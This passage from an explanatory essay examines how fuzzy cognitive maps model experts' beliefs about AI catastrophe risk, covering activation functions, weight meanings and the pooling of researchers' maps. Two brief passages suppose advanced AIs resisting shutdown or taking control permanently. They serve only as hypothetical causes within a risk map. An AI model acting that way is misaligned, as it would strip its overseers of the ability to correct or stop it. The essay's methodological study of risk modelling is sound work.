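The on/off function gives Researchers 1 and 2 the same result and cannot show whether Researcher 3 expects less risk than today or the same amount. The plain sigmoid gives Researcher 2 a higher Risk value than Researcher 1. Its values are never negative, so when Researcher 1's Safeguards deteriorate, they fall only to 0.35. The arrow from Safeguards to Risk has a weight of −0.6, and multiplying that by a positive value gives a negative number, so even badly weakened safeguards lower Researcher 1's Risk value. Researcher 2's map has no such arrow.

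The sigmoid also turns a total of zero into 0.5, so a concept without causes settles at 0.5 and starts to influence others. *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2024) describes this problem. If the analyst runs Researcher 3's map without holding any concept fixed, Racing rises to 0.5 although nothing in the map causes it, and pushes Capability up. With memory, Racing settles at about 0.66, the one number that this sigmoid leaves unchanged. The rescaled rule avoids the problem because a concept at 0.5 passes nothing on.

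Memory has its own drawback with the clipped-linear function, because a steady influence adds to a concept's value at every step until it hits the limit. Risk therefore ends at 1 for both Researchers 1 and 2, and at −1 for Researcher 3.

The usual way to correct for the sigmoid's effect is to run the map once without any intervention and subtract that baseline from the result with the intervention, as Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2022) explain in *Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*. In the example, holding Capability at 1 then raises Risk by 0.06 for both Researchers 1 and 2 and lowers it by 0.01 for Researcher 3. The signs are right again, but the difference between the first two researchers has almost disappeared.

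Other people's examples behave in the same way. Knight and colleagues ran a map of three concepts with a linear function, a step function, and a sigmoid both with and without memory for every concept. The concepts finished in a different order each time. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn caution that changing *f* can alter the results more than changing the map, and can reverse them.

The choice of function can also determine whether the map predicts cycles. Nápoles and colleagues ran a small map of predators, prey and grass that settled under a sigmoid but cycled under tanh. In Researcher 2's map, if the race intensifies once and the analyst then leaves the map alone, the clipped-linear function passes on 0.60 to Capability, 0.36 to Risk and 0.22 to Regulation. Racing falls to −0.13, and the disturbance dies out. With a three-valued function, which turns any positive total into 1 and any negative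 total into −1, the same map repeats an eight-step cycle of races and crackdowns indefinitely.

The map that Panda and colleagues extracted from Kissinger's article on AI ends in a four-step limit cycle, which they interpret as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. In one phase, generative AI spreads and human knowledge grows. Next, leaders govern ethically, though risks appear. Then misinformation spreads, along with better education and scientific discoveries. Finally, AI is in wide use again, but without ethical leadership. The article never mentions such a cycle. Panda and colleagues plot each concept as either active or inactive, and Osoba and Kosko report that maps with on/off concepts usually end in a limit cycle. The waves may therefore come from the method rather than from anything Kissinger and his co-authors believed.

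Engineers can choose *f* by checking which function best fits their measurements. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* cites comparisons in which the sigmoid did best. Nobody has measurements of AI catastrophes, so the choice has to rest on what the values mean. If zero stands for "as today", *f* should map zero to zero and allow negative values, which favors clipped-linear or tanh. An analyst should still run the other functions and report only the results that hold under all of them. In the example, under every function, greater capability raises Risk for Researchers 1 and 2 but not for Researcher 3.

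### What +0.6 could mean

Researchers 1 and 2 both gave the arrow from Capability to Risk a weight of +0.6, but they may not have meant the same thing. One might mean the size of the effect, so that a full-scale rise in capability raises risk by 0.6. The other might mean a probability, believing that luck partly determines whether more capable AI makes the world more dangerous, and that it would in 60% of cases. A researcher might also use the weight to express confidence, if she is 60% sure of the theory behind the arrow and therefore 60% sure that capability has any effect on risk.

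The literature is divided on what a weight means. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn distinguish two approaches. In the "causal" approach, which they trace to Kosko's original 1986 paper, a weight represents certainty that one thing causes another. In the "dynamical" approach, it represents the size of the influence. The dynamical approach spread because workshop participants found it more intuitive. Kosko's recent papers describe a weight as a degree of causal influence, which sounds closer to size than to certainty.

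For AI risk, the two readings can rank the same arrows in opposite orders. A researcher might be nearly certain that publishing a new training method speeds up AI progress slightly. They might be only half convinced that advanced AIs would resist being switched off, but think the danger would be enormous if they did. The second arrow gets the larger weight if weights mean size, and the first does if they mean certainty.

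The update rule fits better with reading a weight as the size of an effect, because it adds influences, and adding makes sense for amounts. Researcher 1's 0.96 is the sum of a direct influence of 0.6 and an indirect one of 0.36. If these were instead the chances that two independent routes lead to more danger, the chance that at least one does would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.64), or about 0.74. The interviewer should therefore ask how large the effect is, and record separately how sure the researcher is.

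Even then, the researchers need to agree on what a full-scale change is. If Researcher 1 takes Capability = 1 to mean AI that surpasses people at everything and Researcher 2 takes it to mean somewhat better chatbots, the same weight of +0.6 describes very different beliefs. Knight and colleagues mention one solution, which is to define each concept's scale by a best and a worst case.

Nápoles and colleagues also point out that people explain a weight in terms of changes ("more of this leads to more of that"), but the update rule normally multiplies it by the concept's level. A concept that is high and stable would then keep pushing the concepts it affects up or down. They propose treating all values as changes, which the example also does by starting every concept at zero.

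### Causes that work only together

In many arguments about AI catastrophe, several things must go wrong at once. Weak safeguards do little harm if AI systems can't do much, and highly capable systems may be safe if the safeguards hold. The update rule can't represent this dependence because it adds influences together. If the analyst holds Safeguards at −1 and leaves Capability at zero on Researcher 1's map, Risk rises by 0.6, the same amount as if Capability rose to 1 and Safeguards stayed at zero.

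Making Risk an on/off concept partly solves this problem. The analyst could replace Safeguards with "safeguard failure", give both causes a weight of +0.6, and set the threshold for Risk at 1. Risk then turns on only when both causes are present, because each contributes 0.6 and together they contribute 1.2. But Risk can then take only two values, and someone also has to ask the researcher for the threshold.

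A researcher who assigns a weight also assumes that more of the cause always pushes the effect in the same direction. Causal Map's *Our approach is minimalist* gives the example of a harvest, which cooler weather can save from heat but extreme cold can ruin. Regulation of AI might work like this if moderate rules strengthen safeguards while very harsh ones push developers into secret projects with no safeguards. A weight also implies that a fall in the cause has the opposite effect of an equal rise. Researcher 2's arrow from Risk to Regulation therefore implies that governments will repeal their rules when AI becomes safer, which Researcher 2 may not believe.

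Carvalho and Tomé (1999), in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and fuzzy cognitive maps*, argue that standard maps can't represent relationships that are nonlinear or asymmetric in these ways, and they propose replacing the weights with rules, such as "if capability is high and safeguards are weak, risk rises a lot". The original rule-based maps still had trouble representing the joint impact of several causes on one effect, so Zdanowicz and Petrovic, in *New mechanisms for reasoning and impacts accumulation*, add a type of relationship for it.

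Rules describe a researcher's beliefs more faithfully, but they take far more work. With three levels for each cause, covering every combination takes nine rules for two causes and 27 for three, which is about as much work as filling in the tables of a Bayesian network. Rules are also harder to pool, because two researchers' tables of if-then statements can't be averaged as simply as weights of +0.6 and +0.2. A sensible compromise might be to keep ordinary weights and ask for rules only where a researcher insists that two causes matter in combination.

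### Time and irreversibility

The update rule moves every influence along one arrow per step, however long that would take in reality. On Researcher 2's map, greater capability makes the world more dangerous in one step, and governments respond to the danger with binding rules in the next. The first might take weeks and the second several years. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn that mixing fast and slow influences can produce misleading results. They mention giving slow influences small weights as one fix, but add that this won't always make sense. In a map of AI risk, it would confuse a late effect with a weak one, and even a strong law can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before it comes into force.

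Knight and colleagues concentrate on fixed points, partly because the method leaves time undefined. They also cite the argument that the early steps of a run don't matter for long-term policy. That is reasonable for their case study, the growth of a bio-based economy around the Humber estuary in England, but an AI catastrophe might happen during the early steps. When the analyst pushes Capability by 0.5 on Researcher 2's map, Risk climbs to 0.30 at step 2 and doesn't begin to fall until step 6, after the new rules have slowed the race and the slower race has held back capability. Reporting only the fixed point of 0.27 would omit this period of greatest danger, and the analyst can't tell from the map whether it lasts months or decades.

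Nápoles and colleagues suggest asking experts how long each cause takes to have its effect, though for simplicity their own method gives all concepts the same unit of time. An analyst with these answers could build the delays into an ordinary map by adding dummy concepts that just pass on the value they receive. If one step is six months and legislation takes two years, she can place three of them between Risk and Regulation. Risk would still settle at 0.27, but it would stay at 0.30 for longer. Carvalho and Tomé (2001), in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps*, extend their rule-based version to express time as well.

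Irreversibility is a harder problem. Researcher 2's loop works because Risk means how dangerous the situation is, and governments can react to danger. If someone relabelled the concept "catastrophe", the same arrow would mean that governments regulate AI after the catastrophe. Surviving governments might well pass strict laws after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population, the threshold in the 2026 panel survey. But regulation would be impossible if nobody were left to govern, or if AI systems had taken control for good.

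A map of AI risk should therefore have separate concepts for warning incidents and irrecoverable catastrophe. Warning incidents can have an arrow to Regulation, but the catastrophe should have no outgoing arrows. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn advise mapmakers to avoid outcomes with only incoming arrows because they make the dynamics dull, but here that structure is accurate.

An irrecoverable catastrophe also has to stay in place once it has happened, but under the ordinary rule it doesn't. If the analyst stops holding Capability at 1, every value on Researcher 1's map drifts back to zero. One solution is to make the catastrophe an on/off concept with an arrow of +1 to itself, which keeps it on provided that the negative arrows into it add up to less than 1. A simpler solution is to end the run as soon as the catastrophe concept switches on.

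A map with a concept like this can settle into more than one state, and the starting values may decide which. Knight and colleagues see that as a drawback, because nobody can measure the starting values exactly and a tiny change in them could lead to a very different outcome. Nápoles and colleagues object to the opposite case, where a map ends up in the same state wherever it starts, so starting values can't represent different scenarios. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe believe that small early differences could permanently decide the outcome. A map that always ends up in the same state would misrepresent that belief, even though it's easier to analyse.

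### Strength of evidence and strength of effect

Some specialists in causal mapping reject numerical weights altogether. In *Causal mapping for evaluators*, Powell, Copestake and Remnant (2023) discuss mapping causal claims from interviews with people affected by aid programmes and similar projects. They warn against taking a large amount of evidence for a link to mean that the link is strong. If nine out of ten AI researchers draw an arrow from Racing to Capability, this shows that most of them believe racing speeds up progress, but the effect might still be small.

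Their other concern is that people rarely indicate the size of an effect consistently when they talk, so a number assigned afterwards can be falsely precise. Causal Map, where Powell works, leaves strength out of its maps for similar reasons. According to its companion page, respondents seldom state strength, and analysts who read the same text rarely agree on it. The fishers at Lake Victoria, for example, said little about strength in their interviews.

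This objection is very damaging to weights that an analyst or a language model infers from text. For example, Panda and colleagues' language model took weights from verbs, but whether an author writes that racing "drives" or "contributes to" progress may be a matter of style. The objection is weaker where an interviewer asks each researcher directly how large an effect is, because the answer, though still only an opinion, is about the effect's size.

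Powell and colleagues prefer to treat a map as an organised store of evidence, which readers can use to check how many sources support a path and how reliable those sources are. This works well for a farming programme, where the sources have seen what happened. Sources on AI catastrophe mostly offer arguments about events that haven't happened, so counting them would measure how popular each argument is.

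Powell and colleagues also describe a problem that affects any attempt to run a map. A pig farmer reports that a grant for diseased animals left him with more cash, and a wheat farmer reports that having more cash led him to buy seed. It doesn't follow that grants for pig disease increase seed purchases, because no single farmer is in both situations. The same problem can occur within one researcher's map. Researcher 3 may have drawn the arrow from Capability to Safeguards while thinking about present-day AI, which can help with safety research, and the arrow from Safeguards to Risk while thinking about systems far beyond human ability. The update rule would still multiply the two weights, but the result of −0.54 wouldn't describe any situation Researcher 3 had considered. The interviewer can guard against this by reading out the whole path and asking whether it holds for the same kind of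 AI throughout.

### Patterns instead of numbers

A map can include doubt about its weights. Szwed mentions versions in which a weight is a range, and others in which it's a pair of numbers, one for the impact and one for the expert's hesitation. The pair would let an interviewer record size and confidence separately. His own method replaces single values with probability distributions, so one run covers many possibilities. It also allows uncertain weights, but his experiments, on a map of how university departments develop, varied only the starting values.

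Suppose each weight in the three maps could be off by 0.2 in either direction, which is modest given how much people's arrows changed when Klintwall and colleagues asked them the same questions twice. With the clipped-linear function and Capability held at 1, Researcher 1's Risk then lies between 0.56 and 1, Researcher 2's between 0.40 and 0.80, and Researcher 3's between −0.80 and −0.28. The first two ranges overlap, so the maps don't establish that Researcher 1 expects a larger increase than Researcher 2, but Researcher 3's Risk falls in every case.

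Kosko holds that fuzzy maps predict patterns like this one, not numbers. He and Osoba prefer to ask experts only for signs, because experts agree on signs more readily than on magnitudes, and the same person may give different magnitudes on different days.

They tested this on a map of the conflict between the United States and China, based on the political scientist Graham Allison's account of how a rising power and an established one can slide into war. Replacing all the weights with −1, 0 or 1 gave similar predictions. The original map ended in something like war for nearly 80% of the scenarios they fed into it, but they counted every scenario as equally likely, so this doesn't mean the chance of war is 80%.

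Reading the maps for patterns answers much of the criticism of weights. In the example, Risk still rises for Researchers 1 and 2 and falls for Researcher 3 if the analyst changes every weight to +1 or −1.

It stops working when influences of opposite sign meet at the same concept. Suppose the interviewer asks Researcher 3 about the arrow from Capability to Risk that both colleagues drew, and Researcher 3 accepts it at the same weight of +0.6. With signs alone, the two influences on Risk cancel out exactly. With weights, Risk settles at 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06, slightly above today's level. If Researcher 3 had said +0.5, it would settle at −0.04, slightly below. A difference of 0.1 in a single weight therefore determines whether this researcher's beliefs imply that more capable AI is dangerous, and few people could state a weight that precisely.

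## Combining individual maps into one

Pooling several researchers' maps should make the result depend less on how precisely any one researcher can state a weight. The calculation is a weighted average, but the analyst must first decide which of the researchers' concepts are the same, how to treat arrows that some of them left out, and whether every map should count equally. In the example of the three imaginary researchers, each of these decisions can change the pooled value of Risk by a third or more.

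### Deciding which concepts match

Suppose the interviewer asks Researcher 2 why the arrow to Regulation starts at Risk. Researcher 2 explains that "risk of catastrophe" meant the risk governments perceive, because governments respond to perceived risk. Researchers 1 and 3 meant the actual danger. All three took the label from the same list, so a shared list doesn't ensure that researchers mean the same thing by a label.

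If the analyst treats the two meanings as one concept, the pooled map contains a path that none of the researchers drew. Researchers 1 and 3 supply the arrow from Safeguards to Risk, and Researcher 2 supplies the arrow from Risk to Regulation. Together, the arrows imply that better safeguards lead to weaker regulation. That would follow if governments always perceived the danger accurately, but none of the researchers claimed that they do.

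The analyst can instead split the concept into actual risk and perceived risk. Researcher 2's arrow from Capability then leads to perceived risk, and only Researcher 1 still has an arrow from Capability to actual risk. The average weight of that arrow across all three researchers drops from +0.4 to +0.2. With Capability held at 1, actual risk settles at 0.20 on the pooled map, half the value for the merged concept.

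Researcher 2 may well believe that capable AI is actually dangerous, as well as that governments see it as dangerous. After the analyst separates actual risk from perceived risk, the interviewer should therefore ask whether capability raises actual risk, and whether actual risk raises perceived risk. The second question is about whether AI will give visible warnings before a catastrophe. If the analyst had merged the two concepts, they would have answered that question without asking anyone.

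Splitting a concept can also remove a disagreement. If Researchers 1 and 3 mean different things by "safeguards", the analyst can give each meaning its own concept, so that their opposite-signed arrows from Capability are no longer on the same link. Pooled Risk only moves from 0.40 to 0.38, but the map now includes two effects of Capability that are missing from the merged version.

A real study has many more labels to match. Özesmi reduced 136 concepts to 12 by hand, and some researchers now use language models to do this. In *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) cut Graham Allison's essay on the danger of war between the United States and China into pieces and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro draw a map of each. The model then removed duplicate labels, sorted the rest into themes, and, within each theme, merged labels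 that seemed to describe the same cause. It collected 75 labels from 16 pieces and reduced them to 28.

When the model was given the whole essay at once, it found only 10 labels and kept 9. So the size of the final map depended heavily on how many pieces Panda and colleagues cut the text into, even though one author wrote all of it. By a standard mathematical test, the maps made from one, two or four pieces had no working feedback, while those made from eight or sixteen did. Panda and colleagues report no comparison with merges made by people.

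Another automatic method, in *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024), uses a language model to turn each concept into a list of numbers and merges concepts whose lists are similar. The merged concept keeps all their arrows. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to judge whether two causal variables can be merged. A method like this would probably merge actual and perceived risk, since writers discuss them in similar words.

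Letting a language model propose merges seems reasonable, as long as the researchers who supplied the labels approve them. If the researchers disagree about a merge, the analyst can run the pooled map with and without it.

### Padding and averaging

The analyst next lists every concept that appears in any map, and gives each map a row and a column for every concept on the list. Researcher 1, for instance, has no arrows to or from Regulation. If Researcher 1 had chosen the concepts freely, the weight matrix would have had four rows and four columns, and the analyst would add a fifth of each, filled with zeros. Researcher 2's matrix would need the same for Safeguards. This step is called *zero-padding*. All the matrices then have the same shape, and the analyst can average them cell by cell:

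E = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> E<sub>k</sub>

Here E<sub>k</sub> is researcher *k*'s padded matrix, and w<sub>k</sub> is the share of that researcher's map in the result. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If all three researchers count equally, each share is 1/3, so the pooled weight from Racing to Capability is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6.

Osoba and Kosko give a formula for adding another researcher's map later without starting again. It moves each pooled weight part of the way towards the new researcher's. If a fourth researcher gives the arrow from Capability to Racing a weight of +0.6, the pooled weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + (0.6 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.3. A similar formula updates the variance, which measures how widely the researchers' weights differ.

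Some studies add the maps together without dividing by the number of maps. Özesmi combined the 31 maps of the delta this way, so that agreement strengthened an arrow and opposite signs cancelled. Summed weights have the same signs as averaged ones but are larger in size, which affects the update rule. In the example, the summed weight from Capability to Risk is 1.2, which pushes Risk straight to its limit of 1.

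### What a missing arrow means

The three researchers left nine of the 21 possible entries in their table blank. A researcher may leave an entry blank because they reject the effect, have never considered it, or find the question outside their field. Zero-padding treats all of these as "no effect". Osoba and Kosko accept this when an expert omits a whole concept, because they take the omission to imply that the concept isn't causally relevant. This is plausible when a doctor omits one possible cause of strokes, but less so when an expert on neural networks omits legislation.

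Another convention, at least as common, is to include every arrow that appears in any map and average its weight only over the maps that contain it. Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2023) describe this as the default in *How to Combine Models?* and cite studies of water scarcity, fisheries and Nigerian rice farming that used it.

Both conventions are called a "weighted average", so readers can't always tell which one a study used. For example, *Evaluating poverty alleviation strategies in a developing country*, which pools 160 maps, describes the number in its formula once as how many participants supported a link and once as how many were interviewed.

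The two conventions give these pooled maps:

| Arrow | Who drew it | Average over all three | Average over those who drew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → Capability | 1, 2, 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Capability → Racing | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Capability → Safeguards | 1, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability → Risk | 1, 2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Safeguards → Risk | 1, 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Risk → Regulation | 2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
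| Regulation → Racing | 2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| *Risk when Capability is held at 1* | | *0.40* | *0.60* |

The difference between 0.40 and 0.60 comes entirely from Researcher 3's blank for the arrow from Capability to Risk. If Researcher 3 thinks there is no direct effect, 0.40 is right. If Researcher 3 never considered the arrow, 0.60 is a better summary of what the others believe. Asking Researcher 3 why they left it blank would settle which number to use.

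The choice matters more in larger groups. If one researcher out of a hundred draws an arrow with a weight of +0.6, averaging over only those who drew it leaves it at +0.6, as if the whole field agreed. Schuerkamp and colleagues warn that one person's mistake can survive pooling this way, such as an expert's false belief that exercise makes people eat so much more that it does them no good. Averaging over all hundred researchers instead shrinks the arrow to +0.006, even if the person who drew it is the only specialist in the group.

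Averaging over everyone also mixes up how strong an effect is with how many researchers included it. A pooled weight of +0.2 could mean that all three researchers see a weak effect, or that one sees a strong effect and the other two left the link blank.

Schuerkamp and colleagues suggest borrowing rules from social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual votes into a group decision. Under a majority rule, the pooled map keeps only the arrows that more than half of the participants drew. Under an intersection rule, it keeps only those that everyone drew. They check these two rules and the usual practice of keeping every arrow against nine criteria. All three meet two of the criteria, that the pooled map must include any arrow everyone drew and must not include arrows nobody drew. Only keeping every arrow guarantees that the pooled map has a loop when each individual map has one.

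In the example, the majority rule removes the arrow from Capability to Racing and the arrows to and from Regulation. Researchers 1 and 2 each drew a loop, but the majority map has none. The intersection rule leaves only the arrow from Racing to Capability, so nothing leads to Risk. The majority rule keeps the arrow from Capability to Safeguards because two researchers drew it, even though they disagree about its sign. The criteria of Schuerkamp and colleagues concern only whether an arrow exists, so they don't detect this disagreement.

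For a map of AI risk, no single convention suits every blank. Once the interviewer has asked the follow-up questions, the analyst can count "no effect" as a zero and leave out anyone who abstains:

e<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> e<sub>ij,k</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>

Both sums include only the researchers who answered the question about the arrow from *i* to *j*.

*Developing an eMental health monitoring module for older mourners* treated blanks similarly. The clinicians in this study of software for monitoring bereaved older people rated only some of the links between symptoms, such as hopelessness, and the decision to escalate care, and the study coded the rest as missing values. Next to each pooled weight, the analyst should also print how many researchers answered and how many drew the arrow.

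### Running the pooled map

The rest of the example uses the average over all three researchers. With the clipped-linear function and Capability held at 1, Racing rises to 0.20 and Risk to 0.40 at step 1, while Safeguards stay at zero. Regulation then rises to 0.08, which lowers Racing to 0.18, while Risk remains at 0.40.

Run separately, the researchers' own maps gave 0.96, 0.60 and −0.54, and the mean of these is 0.34. The gap comes from the path through Safeguards. In each individual run, the update rule multiplies that researcher's weight from Capability to Safeguards by the same researcher's weight from Safeguards to Risk:

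| | Capability → Safeguards | Safeguards → Risk | Effect on Risk along this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.36 |
| Researcher 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher 3 | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.54 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.5 | −0.06 |

On the pooled map, the analyst averages the weights on each arrow and then multiplies the averages, which gives 0 × −0.5 = 0. The mean of the individual effects is −0.06, which is the difference between 0.40 and 0.34 and also the covariance between the researchers' weights on the two arrows. Researcher 3 thinks both that capability strengthens safeguards and that safeguards matter most, and averaging the arrows separately loses that connection.

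The pooled map can also give a lower Risk than the individual maps do on average. If the analyst gives Capability a constant input of 0.5 instead of holding its value fixed, pooled Risk settles at 0.22, while the mean of the individual results is 0.31. This happens mainly because only Researcher 1 drew the arrow from Capability back to Racing. Averaging cuts that arrow's weight from 0.6 to 0.2, which weakens the reinforcing loop that made Researcher 1's result so high.

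Özesmi likewise notes that running the combined map of the delta gives different results from running the individual maps and adding up their outputs. *Learning-based aggregation of quasi-nonlinear fuzzy cognitive maps* (2025) treats such differences as a defect and reports that they are often large. Its method adjusts the pooled weights until the combined map resembles the individual maps and produces outputs similar to theirs from the same starting values.

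In the example, an analyst could bring Risk down to 0.34 by raising the pooled Capability-to-Safeguards weight from 0 to +0.12. But this would make the map harder to interpret, since +0.12 is not the average of what the researchers said. Anyone who only wants the average of the researchers' answers can calculate it without a pooled map. The pooled map is more useful for working out what follows if one person's claim about safeguards and another's about regulation are both true.

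In their language-model study of Allison's essay, Panda and colleagues drew maps from three overlapping pieces of the text and tested what each map predicted if the rising power's ambition went unchecked. Two of the maps predicted war and the third did not. An equally weighted mixture of the three predicted war and settled into the same state as the first map. A reader who saw only the mixture's result wouldn't know that one of the maps had not predicted war.

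In their earlier work on Kissinger's article about AI, Panda and colleagues mixed Gemini's map with GPT-4.1's. Gemini's map had a four-step cycle, but the mixture had a two-step cycle that alternated between human knowledge and human understanding. They say that mixing created new patterns that better approximate the underlying system. But they had nothing to compare the patterns with, and a new pattern could equally well be a by-product of combining two models' choices.

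### Giving some researchers more say

So far every researcher's map has counted equally. Osoba and Kosko suggest that the weights could instead reflect each researcher's credibility, judged by test scores, rankings or the accuracy of earlier predictions. In their example, two experts describe how blood clots cause strokes, and the first counts twice as much as the second, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

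Whoever sets the credibility weights can decide the main dispute between the three imaginary researchers. If Researcher 1 counts twice as much as each colleague, pooled Risk rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and the arrow from Capability to Safeguards becomes negative. If Researcher 3 counts double instead, Risk falls to 0.21 and the same arrow becomes positive.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so there is no obvious way to set these weights fairly. Analysts could score researchers' forecasts of AI progress, but someone who predicts benchmark results well may still be wrong about how governments will respond to them. Analysts could also give more weight to people whose maps resemble everyone else's. Özesmi rejected this because it could favor conservative maps at the expense of people who think differently. Instead, Özesmi gave every participant the same weight. The concern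 applies strongly to AI risk, where a small group might be the first to notice a new danger.

Weights for individual arrows are easier to defend. Osoba and Kosko let an expert's weight differ from arrow to arrow, and Schuerkamp and colleagues mention weighting scientists by how experienced they say they are on a particular theme. A specialist in legislation could then count for more on the arrow from Risk to Regulation, and a machine learning engineer on the arrow from Capability to Safeguards. Researchers may overstate their expertise, but they would at least have to do so topic by topic.

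Researchers could also state how sure they are of each arrow. *Participatory modelling for poverty alleviation using fuzzy cognitive maps* built one set of pooled maps from the plain weights and another from weights multiplied by the participant's confidence. Multiplying makes a strong but doubtful effect look like a weak one. Suppose one researcher gives an arrow +0.9 with 50% confidence, and another gives it +0.3 with full confidence. Averaging the multiplied weights gives (0.45 + 0.3) / 2, or about 0.38. If confidence instead determines how much each researcher's estimate counts in the average, the result is (0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.5. The second calculation fits better with reading a weight as the size of an effect, because doubt reduces a researcher's influence on the average without changing their estimate.

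The same poverty study compared plain averaging with *ordered weighted averaging*, which sorts the values given for an arrow and weights each one by its rank, not by who gave it. An analyst can use it to reduce the influence of extreme answers, most simply by taking the median.

### Relevance weights

Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, propose weights that change with the question. They borrow the idea from the law of evidence, where evidence is relevant if it concerns a matter in dispute and makes a disputed fact more or less probable. To estimate how much an expert's map would change the answer, they measure how far its prediction lies from that of the group. The procedure has four steps:

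1. Mix the experts' maps using starting weights, which may be equal.
2. Derive a second map for each expert, by multiplying the expert's weighted matrix by the inverse of the mixture's matrix: P<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> E<sub>k</sub> E<sup>−1</sup>.
3. Put the question to all the derived maps and to their mixture, by switching on the concepts it concerns. Then measure the distance between each derived map's final pattern and the mixture's.
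4. Divide each expert's distance by the sum of all the distances to get that expert's relevance weight, and mix the original maps again with these weights.

The formula in step 2 has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which divides one hypothesis's contribution by the total. The resemblance is only formal, because no new observation enters the calculation. A derived map may contradict the map it came from. In the study of Allison's essay, the third map predicted no war, but the map derived from it predicted war.

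Step 4 gives the most weight to experts whose predictions are furthest from the mixture's, and none to an expert who agrees with it exactly. To simplify the example, we can use the researchers' original maps and compare only their predictions for Risk. Pooled Risk is 0.40, so the distances are 0.56 for Researcher 1, 0.20 for Researcher 2 and 0.94 for Researcher 3, which give relevance weights of 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55. Mixing the maps again with these weights reduces Risk from 0.40 to 0.17, mostly because Researcher 3 disagrees with the others.

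Adigun and colleagues tested the method on seven synthetic experts, each a randomly altered copy of a published map. The map has 13 concepts that affect the risk of ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel. In each copy, every arrow had a 10% chance of changing sign and a 10% chance of disappearing. They also added a little noise to the weights. They treated all seven experts as equally credible and equally qualified to answer.

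They ran the method with equal starting weights and again with unequal ones that gave the first expert a share of 0.5. With unequal weights, the first expert's relevance weight was between 0.083 and 0.127 on the four starting states they tried, and it was the lowest or tied for lowest each time. This is expected because a mixture tends to resemble its largest component, which makes that component's distance from the mixture small. The method can therefore cancel out an analyst's initial trust in an expert.

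In one case, Adigun and colleagues switched on the concept "Age" and the two mixtures gave opposite results. The ordinary mixture settled into a state with no stroke risk, while the relevance-weighted mixture entered a three-step cycle in which stroke risk never stayed off. Older people do have more strokes, so the relevance-weighted mixture gave the better result here.

This is only one question, though. A more complete test would compare each mixture with the original stroke map, and the paper doesn't report how close either came. The result is also somewhat surprising, because the synthetic experts differ only through random damage to a map that the study treats as correct. In this design, an expert who differs from the others has no special insight and may just have more reversed arrows.

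A test on synthetic experts also can't show how the method would work with real ones. The seven versions have the same 13 concepts, so nobody had to match labels or interpret a missing concept. Their errors are independent, whereas AI researchers read the same papers and may make the same mistakes. Real researchers also have reasons for disagreeing, and the experiment can't show whether the method would favor a dissenter with a good argument over one who misunderstood the question. Relevance weights may still be useful as a check. If they change the answer a lot, as they do in the example, the analyst should find out which researcher is responsible and why that researcher disagrees.

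### Averaging or negotiating

A group could also draw a single map together instead of averaging individual ones. Discussion would help with several of the problems above because it can bring out information that an average can't show. Researcher 2 would probably discover within minutes that the others meant something different by "risk", and Researcher 3 could explain the missing arrow from Capability to Risk.

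Group drawing has its own problems, however. Özesmi avoided it in the delta partly because differences in power can stop people from speaking freely and lead to conflict. He also cites an exercise in which eight students failed to agree on a map and had to vote on the arrows. A map settled by vote doesn't show how close each vote was. Schuerkamp and colleagues see one-to-one interviews as a way to let participants speak without their peers judging them. Among AI researchers, junior staff might hesitate to draw an arrow that a well-known colleague, or their employer, has publicly dismissed.

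An advantage of a negotiated map over one combined by formula is that its authors have seen and accepted it. Özesmi quotes the management researcher Colin Eden's warning that a map made by combining individual ones "does not belong to anyone". The pooled map in the example fits this description, because its zero from Capability to Safeguards contradicts both researchers who drew that arrow.

Some projects use both methods. *Stakeholder priorities and conceptualization of One Health*, a study of how people see the links between human and animal health, held individual sessions with key informants and separate group sessions, each lasting about an hour. In a project on AI risk, researchers could first discuss as a group what each concept means and what a full-scale change in it would be, then draw their arrows and set their weights alone. After the analyst averages the maps, the researchers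 could meet again to discuss whether they believe the paths that nobody drew, such as the one from Safeguards through Risk to Regulation. The analyst should keep the individual maps even if the group agrees on a final version, because the agreed map won't show who changed their mind and who gave in.

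## Whether pooled maps are more accurate than individual ones

Supporters of pooling usually make the statistical argument that averaging many maps cancels out individuals' mistakes. The argument depends on how those mistakes are distributed, and some of its assumptions fail for causal maps in general and for AI risk in particular. The best tests with real people come from fisheries, where pooled maps did well, though mostly when judged against what scientists believed.

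### The argument from large numbers

In 1906, 787 visitors to a county fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their combined estimate came within 0.8% of the true weight, as Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025) recount in *Stakeholder diversity matters*. The case for averaging causal maps applies the same idea to every arrow. It has three premises:

1. Each arrow has a true weight, and each researcher's answer is that weight plus an error.
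2. The errors are independent, so knowing one researcher's mistake doesn't help to predict another's.
3. The errors centre on zero, so overestimates and underestimates balance out.

If all three hold, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average approaches the truth as more researchers take part. The average's typical error falls with the square root of the number of researchers, so if individual estimates are typically off by 0.4, the average of 100 is typically off by about 0.04.

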